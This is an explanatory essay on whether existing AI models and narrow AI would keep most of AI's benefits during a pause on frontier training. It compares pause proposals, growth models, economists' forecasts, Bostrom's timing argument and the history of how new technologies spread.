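# Whether existing models and narrow AI would preserve most of AI's benefits during a pause

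## What is claimed, and what a pause would stop

An AI pause is a period in which governments or developers halt the training of artificial intelligence models more capable than the best existing ones, while people keep using the models they already have. Most supporters of a pause cite the danger of accidents, deliberate misuse, or machines that nobody can control. Some add that little would be lost, because today's models, with the help of specialised systems, could still deliver most of the medical, scientific and economic gains that people hope for from AI. This claim can be tested without settling how dangerous AI is, but the test depends on what would stop and what would continue, and proposals differ a good deal on that.

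*Beyond Nvidia* (Kumari, 2026) divides work on AI into two stages, training and inference. Training processes large amounts of data to build a model, and inference uses the finished model to answer a question, write code or summarise a document. Training sets the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, and inference does not change them. Developers usually start with a base model and then post-train it, which means training it further to shape its behaviour or skills. They often do this by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of individual arithmetic operations it uses. A compute cap is a legal limit on that number.

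A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, and training one takes industrial-scale resources. In the Nautilus interview *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the statistician William Fithian says that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. Narrow AI serves one domain or task, such as predicting the structure of proteins, forecasting the weather or looking for tumours in mammograms.

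### Four forms of pause

*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026, describes the bluntest form of pause. It comes from AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. The US government would order AI companies to use all their compute for inference for outside customers and leave any other chips idle. Companies could not train successor models or use their unreleased models for their own research, though their customers would notice little at first. The group offers this as a stopgap, and also proposes a milder, longer-lasting option that reserves perhaps 70 per cent of compute for customers and 25 per cent for safety research that companies must publish. It acknowledges that even under the full version, a company could stockpile training data for later and its engineers would continue to make inference more efficient. It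 also estimates that China would catch up in about a year if the United States stopped alone.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task), has drafted a treaty centered on a compute cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition that forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP, slightly below many near-frontier models of the time, and leaves current applications in use. The halt could last for decades. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, because algorithmic progress (better methods and data) lets developers get a more capable model from the same FLOP, so capabilities can rise under a fixed cap. *International Agreements to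 Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) says flatly that a limit on compute would not by itself pause AI development.

Inference stays legal under such a plan because existing systems are not catastrophically dangerous, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), which sketches a very similar regime. If catastrophically dangerous systems were developed, inspectors would have to monitor inference too, either to look for forbidden work such as the design of biological weapons or to check that chips run only approved models. The freedom to keep using existing models is therefore conditional. A later pause would start with more capable models and more reason to restrict their use.

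A narrower ban would stop only work towards AI that improves AI. It would cover research into making models more capable, the design of AI hardware, coding for AI development, and training on very long tasks that teach general strategic skills. Developers could still train specialist systems for biology, mathematics or chemistry. Of the four forms of pause, this one would allow the most work to continue, but it would also be the most demanding to inspect. Inspectors would have to examine the data and exercises that go into each big training run, whereas a compute cap would only require them to monitor chips. The ban would also forbid some work that a compute cap allows. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models had improved the design of AMD's flagship graphics processor by up to 14 per cent over heavily optimised baselines, which the company estimated was roughly a year of progress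 in under five months. A cap on training would allow this work because it uses inference on a general model, but the narrower ban would forbid it as AI hardware design.

The last form of pause would change which chips are made. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on a "hardwired pause". Three of the Berkeley contributors, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, summarise it for general readers in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*. Governments would end the production of chips capable of training frontier models and permit inference-only chips, some with the weights of an approved model built into the circuit. Owners would retire their old chips as the new ones arrived. The authors think such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient.

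Those chips are not ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) allows one to four years for developing them and warns that users could easily turn some of today's inference chips to training, so inspectors would have to police the existing stock in the meantime. Narrow AI systems need training chips too. In the English version of their article, published in Mint, the three authors suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves" where researchers could still use training-capable chips for work that they declare openly. The size of those preserves would determine how much work on narrow AI could continue during a hardwired pause.

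### The claim and the case against it

The boldest claim that existing models are enough comes from a Semafor journalist. In an article on *AI 2040: Plan A*, an earlier and longer proposal by Kokotajlo's group, the journalist gave the opinion that current capabilities would support "a years-long wave of innovation and economic growth" even if frontier development stopped at once, given more data centres. This is easily mistaken for Kokotajlo's view, but he told the reporter that anyone who wants the growth and abundance has to avoid the risks first. That remark is about safety and includes no estimate of what today's models could do.

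Others are more guarded. Eichengreen and colleagues say that states could reap the economic benefits of inference during a pause, but not how large a share of AI's total benefits these would be. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues, writing from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, want any slowdown to push companies' resources towards safety and towards spreading existing AI faster. They are unsure whether a slowdown would do more good than harm. All of these writers believe that existing models can do a great deal that people and organisations do not yet use them for, which many call a "capability overhang".

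A stronger claim is that the narrow ban on self-improving AI could speed up other technology in the short run. AI progress is uneven because models get better at whatever their developers collect data and build training exercises for, which takes money and skilled labour. The leading companies now devote much of both to coding and to automating AI research. If a law stopped them from automating AI research, the same people and chips could go to biology or materials science. Even on this argument the advantage is temporary, because general models would eventually be less capable than they would have been without the ban. The argument is weakest in assuming that the resources would move to other fields. Investors finance AI companies partly in the hope of very general systems, and without that hope some of the money might leave AI altogether instead of going to biology. The argument also does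 not apply to a full freeze, which would prevent anyone from training the large biology model.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI write that their agreement "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities" and list this among its drawbacks, along with the burden on industry and financial markets. They don't claim that the loss would be small, but they accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence is worse.

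Opponents of a pause hold that the largest gains will come from models more capable than today's, and some researchers who study limits on AI agree that the gains could be very large. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which looks for conditions under which countries would choose a moratorium, describes the possible benefits of superintelligence for science, medicine and productivity as enormous. Finke assumes that the governments at the negotiating table would expect unrestricted AI to raise economic growth substantially and for a long time. If these expectations are right, a pause could do great harm by delaying the benefits. Suppose that only a future model would discover a treatment that would save 500,000 lives a year. Delaying it by two years would mean a million deaths that later progress could not undo. Some opponents would accept a real risk of catastrophe to have such treatments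 sooner.

A pause could forgo large benefits even if further progress would not lead to superintelligence. An assistant that gets one task in five wrong may be worthless for a job where one that errs once in a thousand is very valuable, so a series of slightly better models could open whole fields of use. Growth also compounds, so a loss in the early years of a pause carries forward into all the later ones. There is also reason to doubt that a pause would end on time, and two years of forgone progress might turn into twenty. None of the treaties in Finke's survey, which runs from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, sets out criteria for ending the treaty entirely.

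Both sides rely on premises that they seldom test. The invented treatment counts against a pause only if existing models and narrow systems could not find it in the same time, and only if discovery, rather than clinical trials, approval or manufacture, determines when patients receive it. Those who expect to lose little assume both that the unexploited capability is large and that people will use it during the pause.

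### Three groups of benefits

Sorting AI's benefits by the least capable kind of system that could deliver them makes the dispute easier to analyze. Narrow AI is enough for some benefits. For example, a hospital that wants a second reader for its mammograms doesn't need a general system. Campaigners for a pause generally don't try to stop such tools. PauseAI (2024) would stop the training of general systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023 until developers can show that those systems are safe, but it says that it does not target image recognition for diagnosing cancer.

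Other benefits need a general-purpose model, but an existing one is enough. Here, an existing model is one whose training ended before the pause began. Its weights no longer change, but engineers can make it more useful by putting it inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or automatic checks. It can also become less useful as the world changes, because its training data contain little or nothing from after a certain date, its knowledge cutoff.

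The remaining benefits require a more capable general model than any yet trained. A full freeze on frontier training would hold back only these benefits, provided it still allowed narrow AI and the use of existing models. How much would be lost in a pause therefore depends on how many of AI's hoped-for benefits fall in this group and how soon they would otherwise arrive.

Whether existing models can deliver a benefit also depends on the period considered. Suppose chemists would find a certain antibiotic in twelve years with today's models, and in five with the models of 2029. Existing models could then deliver the antibiotic within fifteen years, but not within eight.

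"Existing" is also ambiguous, because a company may have trained a model that it has not released. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats longer delays before release as a separate policy from limits on development, with laboratories continuing to build models but holding new ones back for safety tests. If a pause began while such models were waiting, the public could still receive better AI afterwards, provided the rules let companies release them. But PauseAI wants an international agency to approve deployments as well as large training runs, and the inference-only chips of the hardwired pause might run only approved models. The benefits that survive therefore depend on whether lawmakers allow the release of models trained before the pause.

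### The retained share

To say how much a pause preserves, one needs a measure. The retained share is the benefit that people receive with a pause, divided by the benefit that they would have received without it, over a stated period:

retained share = total benefits with the pause ÷ total benefits without it

An example with invented rates illustrates the measure. Suppose the benefits of AI amount to 100 in the year before the pause. During the pause, they still grow by 20 per cent a year, only through diffusion, as more people and firms learn to use existing AI. The diffusion lag is the time between a technology becoming usable and its wide, productive use, and a long lag leaves much of this growth still to come. Without a pause, new frontier models raise the growth rate to 40 per cent. Benefits in the first year are then 120 with the pause and 140 without it, and in the second year 144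 and 196.

| Years of pause | Total with pause | Total without pause | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 140 | 86% |
| 2 | 264 | 336 | 79% |
| 5 | 893 | 1,532 | 58% |
| 7 | 1,550 | 3,339 | 46% |
| 10 | 3,115 | 9,774 | 32% |

The rows differ only in the length of the pause, with the same models, users and growth rates in each. Supporters of a pause who say that existing AI preserves most of the benefits are right for any pause of up to six years, but wrong from the seventh year on. Their claim therefore needs to specify a period. This is a problem for the debate because one party has in mind a stopgap of about a year and another a treaty that may last for decades.

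The result is just as sensitive to the gap between the two growth rates. If frontier progress raised growth only from 20 to 25 per cent, the retained share over ten years would be about 75 per cent instead of 32. Much of the disagreement about pauses stems from different views of the size of that gap, which people on either side rarely estimate.

Measuring the retained share only up to the last day of the pause also treats every delayed benefit as lost. A drug that reaches patients a month later counts for nothing. If the pause in the illustration ended after two years and growth returned to 40 per cent, the world would from then on be about eleven months behind the course it would otherwise have taken. In any given year, it would also have about 27 per cent less benefit. These figures describe the same gap, although the first makes it sound milder. The gap might even close, since developers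 would leave the pause with chips they had not been able to use for training. The AI Futures Project expects that such a stock could set off very fast progress once an international agreement ended, and regards this as a danger.

Partial slowdowns cost less time than one might guess. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models the date T at which a developer reaches a given level of capability when it devotes a share x of its compute to research:

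e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε · (e^(γT₀) − 1)

Here x₀ and T₀ are the share and the date at full speed, ε governs how strongly research responds to compute, and γ is the rate at which research capacity grows as the developer acquires more chips. With the paper's calibration, cutting the research share from 50 to 25 per cent moves the date from 18 months to 22.1. The delay is only about four months because the slower developer does its later work with more hardware. As x approaches zero, however, the date moves later without limit, so the delay from a complete halt depends on when the pause ends.

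Delaying new knowledge and most goods does real but limited harm, because a proof or a cheaper battery that arrives a year late still benefits everyone who comes after. But a patient who dies before a delayed treatment arrives never benefits from it. The retained share doesn't reflect this difference because it adds up benefits regardless of who receives them.

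## What growth models and economists' forecasts imply

The earlier example used invented growth rates of 20 per cent a year with a pause and 40 per cent without one. Economists have tried to estimate real ones, either by modelling an economy with much better AI or by asking informed people for forecasts. None of the work discussed here simulates a freeze on frontier training, so applying it to a pause requires some interpretation.

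### How a growth model turns AI into output

In a standard growth model, an economy produces goods and services from capital (machines and buildings), labour and technology, meaning the ideas that let the same people and machines produce more. Capital alone cannot sustain growth, because each extra machine adds less than the one before if the number of workers stays the same. Long-run growth therefore depends on new ideas, which come from researchers. Ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, so a country needs more and more researchers to keep technology growing at a steady rate. The size of the population eventually limits how many researchers it can have.

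AI can loosen this limit in two ways. As a tool, it makes each person more productive, but the number of people stays the same. As a worker or researcher in its own right, it adds to the workforce, and firms can add more such workers by buying more chips. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, models one economy of each kind. In Tool World, output Y is

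Y = K^α · (A · L)^(1−α)

where K is capital, A is technology, L is the number of human workers and α, set at 0.35, is the share of output that goes to capital. In Agent World, AI agents join the human workers:

Y = K^α · (A · (L + ω·N))^(1−α)

Here N is the number of agents and ω is the number of human workers that one agent can replace, between 1 and 10. Similarly, in research, a tool makes a human researcher 10 to 90 per cent more productive, whereas an agent is an additional researcher equivalent to between 1 and 20 humans.

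Agent World also contains a feedback loop. Firms spend part of GDP on computing hardware, and the number of agents rises in proportion to the hardware. More agents produce more output and ideas, and the extra output pays for more hardware. The price of hardware also falls by 15 per cent a year. From a "takeoff" year between 2026 and 2030, cheaper hardware also lets firms run more agents on each unit. Sytsma uses this last effect to represent AI that helps to build more AI.

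### RAND's two worlds

Sytsma ran both economies 1,000 times from 2025 to 2045, each time drawing the uncertain quantities at random from wide ranges.

| Economy | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

In Sytsma's model, tools add 0.2 percentage points a year to growth. Agents add a further 3.8 points on average, or 2.6 at the median. The average depends heavily on a few runs in which growth explodes. Sytsma gives inconsistent ratios for the size of the agent economy relative to the tool economy in 2045: "nearly four" in one place, about three in others, and 3.6 in the key findings. At the median growth rates, the ratio is only about 1.65.

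On these figures, tools deliver very little of what AI could offer. In 2045 they add 3 per cent to GDP while agents add 268 per cent, so Tool World gets about 1 per cent of the gain in Agent World, or about 5 per cent at the median growth rates. Tool World does much better when the comparison covers total output, most of which the economy would have produced without any AI. Sytsma calculates that Tool World would need 10 to 23 per cent more output to be as good as Agent World, depending on how strongly a planner dislikes risk, so by that measure it keeps at least four-fifths of the total. The calculation also discounts future output at 8 per cent a year, which reduces the weight of the years in which most of the gap opens up.

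In most runs the agent economy begins to pull away only after 10 to 15 years. A two-year pause would therefore cost little while it lasted. The loss would come later, in the 2030s and 2040s, because very fast growth would begin two years late. Sytsma estimates something close to this by asking what it would be worth to bring the takeoff forward by one year, in multiples of GDP in 2025:

| Discount rate | Median | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
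|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 5.9 |
| 8% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| 12% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.3 |

At the middle discount rate, each month is worth about 5 per cent of GDP, or 1.4 trillion dollars for the United States. This figure supports the case against a pause, but it includes growth that would happen without AI. Sytsma moves the whole path of output forward by a year, from the takeoff to 2045, and counts all the extra output as a gain. By the same formula, an economy without AI that grew at 1.8 per cent a year would gain nearly 0.2 of a year's GDP, about a third of the median estimate. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out any gains after 2045.

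### What the model assumes

Most of the growth gap between the two worlds follows from how Sytsma defines them. Only humans work in Tool World, and their number grows by 0.5 to 0.7 per cent a year. Agents in Agent World are perfect substitutes for humans, and in many runs there are millions or billions of them by 2045. Sytsma calls the difference in growth unsurprising. The simulations assume that such agents exist, so they show how large the difference would be but are not evidence that the agents will be built.

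Sytsma also assumes that the agents are safe and do what people want, and that the economy absorbs them without unemployment or unrest. The model includes limits on electricity only indirectly. The results depend most on how many agents a given amount of hardware can support. Sytsma classes this number as "highly speculative" and uses a range that spans a factor of 1,000. In about 2 per cent of runs, where hardware is scarce and agents are inefficient, Tool World does slightly better than Agent World.

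The bigger problem with applying Tool World to a pause is that it doesn't include a freeze on frontier training. Sytsma describes it as a continuation of current AI development, with powerful but narrow systems under human control. Developers in Tool World can keep improving their tools, which a freeze would partly prevent. Tool World also rules out agents, while a freeze would let people keep using the ones that already exist.

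Tool World also leaves out most of what people now use AI for. Its tools help only researchers, who make up about 0.5 per cent of the workforce. In Tool World, a programmer or an accountant with an AI assistant produces no more than before until researchers' new ideas raise productivity for everyone. The 0.2 points are therefore a poor estimate of what existing models could add, and probably too low.

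The simulations are more informative about where the largest gains come from. When agents make up less than a quarter of the research workforce, they raise growth only slightly. In runs where they make up more than 90 per cent, Agent World's annual growth rate is over 30 percentage points higher than Tool World's by 2045. If this is even roughly right, a pause would forgo much larger gains by delaying the full automation of research than by delaying only somewhat better assistants.

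### Estimates from tasks

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates AI's effect on overall productivity by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI can do more cheaply than people by the average saving on those tasks. He finds a rise of about 0.07 percentage points a year, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. He thinks most of the tasks AI can affect are of low value, hard to automate reliably, or both. The article *Eureka all day long* points out that he assumes AI is cheaper for only about 5 per cent of tasks, partly on the basis of research from 2023. A saving of 14 per cent on those tasks would raise productivity by 0.7 per cent over a decade, which matches his annual figure.

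Acemoglu's calculation is closer to a freeze than anything in the RAND report, because it takes AI's abilities as given and estimates what they are worth. But it does little to support the case for a pause. If existing models are worth so little, a pause preserves little, and the calculation doesn't estimate the value of the better models that a pause would delay.

The result also depends heavily on the inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used estimates of the tasks that GPT-4 could do inside a scaffold. They got 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, roughly seven to eighteen times Acemoglu's figure. Over ten years that would make the economy about 5 to 14 per cent more productive. Of the estimates discussed here, theirs probably comes closest to estimating what an existing model could add, although GPT-4 has since fallen well behind the frontier.

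Aghion and Bunel expect AI's boost to growth to be temporary unless AI also automates the production of ideas. A model that never improves can raise output as firms adopt it. Once they have adopted it wherever it is profitable, output stays higher but grows no faster than before. A scenario in *AI macroeconomic impact modelling*, by the consultancy Oxford Economics, follows a similar pattern, although it does not assume that models stop improving. Faster adoption lifts world growth to nearly 3 per cent a year in the 2030s, against 2.4 per cent in the baseline, and the boost fades as adoption approaches saturation. Existing models could keep adding to growth during a short pause, but that contribution would run out during a pause of several decades.

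### Bottlenecks and explosive growth

The growth economist Charles Jones argues that the tasks hardest to automate limit overall output. Suppose a research project takes ten months, four for reading, coding and analysis and six for laboratory experiments. AI that did the desk work instantly would shorten the project to six months, so the same team could finish two-thirds more projects in a given period. Making the AI even better at desk work would not shorten the project further.

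Jones's argument implies that a pause would forgo less only if the next few generations of models would run into the same bottlenecks as today's. If existing models have already cut the desk work from four months to one, a much better model that still cannot speed up the experiments could save at most one more month. But a model that halved the six months of experiments would save three. A system that can do the hard tasks becomes more valuable as the easy ones take less time.

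Sytsma's agents face no such bottleneck because they can replace a human in any job. Sytsma accepts that if agents and people instead needed each other, growth in Agent World would probably be much lower, and the number of people would limit it, as it does in Tool World.

*GATE* (2025), a model from the research organisation Epoch AI, supports the opposite view. It simulates investment, the split of computing power between training and inference, and the share of tasks that AI has automated. Research improves both hardware and software, which increases the effective supply of computing power. Training makes more tasks automatable, while inference supplies the digital workers that do them. Under these assumptions, a freeze would stop more tasks from becoming automatable, but firms could still add digital workers for the tasks that already are. Jones's argument suggests that adding these workers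 would soon bring diminishing returns, because people would still have to do the remaining tasks.

In GATE, investors can't expand the stock of chips or other capital overnight, but its default runs still produce explosive growth, meaning growth far above anything in recent history. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* also describes a version with uncertain investors and workers who take time to change jobs. The researchers now think explosive growth could occur in more circumstances than they had expected. One reason GATE predicts it is that the simulated economy invests vast sums in AI. Epoch AI accepts that no single model can include every bottleneck, but worries that adding more of them to get less extreme results amounts to choosing the answer. Leaving bottlenecks out raises the same concern, because that choice also affects how much growth the model predicts.

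### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey behind the Chicago Fed paper between October 2025 and February 2026. The sample had 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with excellent records of prediction, and 401 members of the public. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 economists and AI experts, about 3 per cent of whom completed the survey. They reweighted the economists' answers to correct for differences between those who replied and those who didn't.

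The participants forecast American GDP growth, first overall and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress to 2030. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is an assistant that can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. With moderate progress, it can do nearly all such jobs that take five days, and laboratories run partly by AI make rapid advances in solar cells. With rapid progress, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and research that now takes years takes months or days. Economists gave slow progress a probability of 39 per cent, moderate progress 47 per cent and rapid progress 14 per cent.

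| Group | Overall, 2025–2029 | Rapid, 2025–2029 | Overall, 2045–2049 | Rapid, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The forecasts for moderate progress lie between the overall and the rapid ones. An overall forecast should be roughly the average of the forecasts for the three scenarios, weighted by their probabilities, so one can estimate the economists' figure for slow progress. If moderate progress means growth of about 2.65 per cent in 2025–2029, slow progress means about 2 per cent. This estimate is rough because medians do not average exactly. On these figures, annual growth under slow progress would be around 0.6 percentage points lower than under moderate progress and around 1.3 points lower than under rapid progress.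 The larger gap would leave the economy about 6 per cent smaller after five years.

These numbers are small compared with RAND's 3.8 points, and tiny compared with explosive growth, but their effects add up over time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, puts American GDP in 2050 at 54.7 trillion dollars with rapid progress, a quarter more than the 43.7 trillion in the overall forecast. The economists expected modest growth partly because earlier technologies took decades to produce economic gains and because power plants and data centres take years to build.

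Of the survey evidence here, the difference between the scenarios comes closest to measuring the loss from slower AI progress, but it does not measure the loss from a pause. AI continues to improve until 2030 even in the slow scenario, and a pause that began in late 2026 would start with newer models than any the participants had seen when they answered. A world of rapid progress probably also differs from a world of slow progress in other ways, as Karger and colleagues caution, so one can't attribute the whole gap to AI. The survey also did not ask for forecasts of a world without AI, which one would need to calculate the share of AI's benefits that a pause would preserve.

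Economists were also much less sure about growth in a world of rapid progress, and their range for 2045–2049 was 1 to 7 per cent. Karger and colleagues found that participants disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how capable AI would become. Two people could therefore agree on which models a pause would prevent and still disagree widely about how much the economy would lose. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an extreme case in which GDP is 32 per cent higher by 2030. The economists' forecast for rapid progress implies a gain of only about 4 per cent over their overall forecast by then.

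### A slowdown with very fast growth

People sometimes cite *AI 2040: Plan A* as a vision of how the world could slow AI down and still become rich. In this scenario by AI Futures Project, the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. World GDP grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70 per cent a year, according to a footnote quoted by a reader beneath the announcement. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* notes that the group has kept revising the scenario since its release in July 2026, so the figure may have changed.

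None of this growth comes from the models of 2026. Governments in the plan let AI reach the level of top human experts in the early 2030s, then hold it there until 2040. They limit robot production but do not stop it. The plan is therefore much closer to RAND's Agent World than to a freeze. According to the footnote, growth would have been even faster without these limits.

If the group's economic model is right, the scenario suggests that freezing AI at today's level would forgo most of the gains, because they come from systems that do not yet exist. The scenario supports pausing later, once AI can do most kinds of expert work. Even for that, it is weak evidence, because the group's own model produced the 200-fold growth figure, for a world the group designed to be worth aiming for.

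### Lives lost to delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the strongest case that delay would lead to more deaths. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and he thinks superintelligence could save most of them. His argument combines an ethical premise with several predictions, and one can accept some of them without the rest.

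Bostrom adopts the ethical premise that only the interests of people now alive count, to see what follows from it. On this view, human extinction is terrible because it would kill eight billion people, but not because it would prevent future generations from existing. The online version, also titled *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that anyone deciding what is best overall would have to consider other important factors. In 2003, Bostrom argued that if future people count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely.

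He then assumes that a successful superintelligence would nearly abolish ageing. People now alive can expect about 40 more years on average. If everyone's risk of death fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching superintelligence with a probability x of killing everyone then raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97 per cent. This startling threshold comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If better medicine added only 20 years to people's lives, launching would be worthwhile only at a risk below 33 per cent.

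Those figures compare launching now with never launching. A pause is a question of timing, and here Bostrom assumes that safety research lowers the risk at a steady rate r while people continue to die at a rate m₀, about 2.5 per cent a year. With an initial risk p₀ and a death rate m₁ after success, the best delay is

t* = (1/r) · ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

Waiting is worthwhile roughly as long as another year of safety work reduces the probability of catastrophe by more than 2.5 percentage points, which is a person's chance of dying in that year. With an initial risk of 20 per cent that halves every year, the formula gives a best delay of about two and a half years. If the risk falls by only a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months when the initial risk is 20 per cent and more than nine years when it is 50 per cent. Valuing the near future more than the distant future makes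 the best delay longer, unless life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström rejects the conclusion as accelerationism, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. He objects on his own behalf as well as that of future generations, because he is 58 and fears that the race to superintelligence will kill him before he is 65. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, another critic expects people to quote the calculation as vague support for going faster, although it sets aside most of the moral and practical problems.

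The premise most relevant to existing models is that nothing else will greatly reduce death rates in the meantime. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of human level would reduce them quickly, since new treatments must pass long clinical trials and then reach billions of people. The same delays might apply to treatments that superintelligence invented. Even so, if trials and distribution always took ten years, starting a year late would mean finishing a year late, and people would die in the extra year. But such delays make it less likely that a launch would save most of the 62 million people who die in the following year, and they give other treatments more time to arrive.

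Bostrom makes an exception for effective ageing treatments. If specialised AI or ordinary medical research produced them, the best time to launch superintelligence could be much later. He imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 per cent within five years. They might then wait 50 years for safer AI, with a lower risk of death than people face in ten years of waiting today. He finds such a breakthrough more plausible if human-level AI is still decades away.

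In many of Bostrom's simulations, the best plan is to develop human-level AI quickly and then wait some months or a few years before deploying it widely, because researchers can learn more about safety from the real system than from its predecessors. A pause at today's level of AI would come too early to bring that advantage, and he warns that any pause might cause a recession or become permanent. Even a perfectly run pause would harm some people more than others. A healthy 20-year-old could wait ten years for a treatment and still have most of a lifetime to benefit from it, while many people in their eighties would die before it arrived.

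## How slowly new technology spreads

Economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected only modest growth, partly because earlier inventions spread slowly. That slow spread can also be an argument for a pause. If firms need 20 years to make good use of the models they already have, better models might add little in the meantime, and a pause of a year or two would then give up few of AI's benefits. The strength of this argument depends on why earlier technologies took so long to spread.

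### Electric motors in factories

The best-known case is electrification, described by the economic historian Paul David (1990). In 1899, electric lighting had reached only 3 per cent of American homes, and electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories. Both took roughly two more decades to reach half. Robert Solow complained in 1987 that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and David remarked that people in 1900 might have said the same of the dynamo.

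In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the power from the shaft to each machine. The first owners to electrify mostly replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts, so the work hardly changed. The larger gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor, which many did only in the 1920s. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order the work required. In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) traces this change from 1880 to 1930 and finds that electricity reduced the energy needed to drive the machines, but that the greater output from the same labour and capital mattered more.

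The owners had good reason to wait. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes David's explanation that it did not pay to scrap working plants designed for steam or water power. Electricity was not the only cause of the surge in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe had stopped and wages were rising, which gave employers another reason to reorganise.

An insurer whose staff paste letters into a chatbot one at a time is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but changed nothing else. The insurer might gain more by redesigning its claims department around its current model than by buying a newer one, and it could carry out the redesign during a pause.

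### Adoption lags across countries

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies, including steamships, railways, telephones and personal computers, in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Their 2008 draft gives a mean lag of 47 years but a median of 35, because some lags were extremely long. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. The average lag shrank by about four years for each decade later that a technology was invented.

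Comin and Hobijn estimate when a technology arrived in a country, not when most people there were using it. They infer the date from the shape of the growth in use, which is steep soon after arrival and then flattens. By this measure, AI's lag is already over in much of the world, since people in more than 70 countries use ChatGPT in large numbers. The 45-year figure is therefore not an estimate of how long AI will take to pay off.

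How intensively people use a technology is more relevant than how soon it arrives. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies but falling further behind in how much they used them. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this work to 31 technologies. The average adoption lag fell from 50 years for pre-1950 technologies to 15 for post-2000 ones. Developing economies still use the technologies they adopt only about half as intensively as advanced economies do, although this gap shows signs of narrowing for the newest technologies.

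Fink and colleagues attribute the slow spread of new technology partly to what people need besides the technology. Cars needed roads, petrol stations and repair shops. Workers have to learn new skills, and firms may need new management practices or even a new business model. Most of this work can continue while the technology stays the same, and much of it would still be unfinished when a short pause ended.

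### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains why a new technology can seem useless for years while firms are preparing to profit from it. The paper studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computers, which change how people work in most industries. A firm that adopts one has to redesign its processes and train its staff, and its managers need time to gain experience. The firm pays for all this, but the national accounts record little of what it gets in return.

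Suppose that 10 of a firm's 100 workers spend a year figuring out how the other 90 should use AI. Output falls by a tenth while the payroll stays the same, so measured productivity drops, even though the firm is building something of value. Later, output rises without visible new input, and measured productivity overstates the improvement. Plotted over time, the error in measured productivity first dips and then rises, like the letter J.

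In their 2018 working paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues write the error in productivity growth as

measured growth − true growth = (r·K/Y)·g_K − (z·I/Y)·g_I

where K is the stock of unrecorded assets, I is new investment in them, r and z are their prices, Y is output, and each g is a growth rate. In the early years investment grows faster than the stock, so the second term dominates and measured growth is too low. The error disappears once both grow at the same steady rate.

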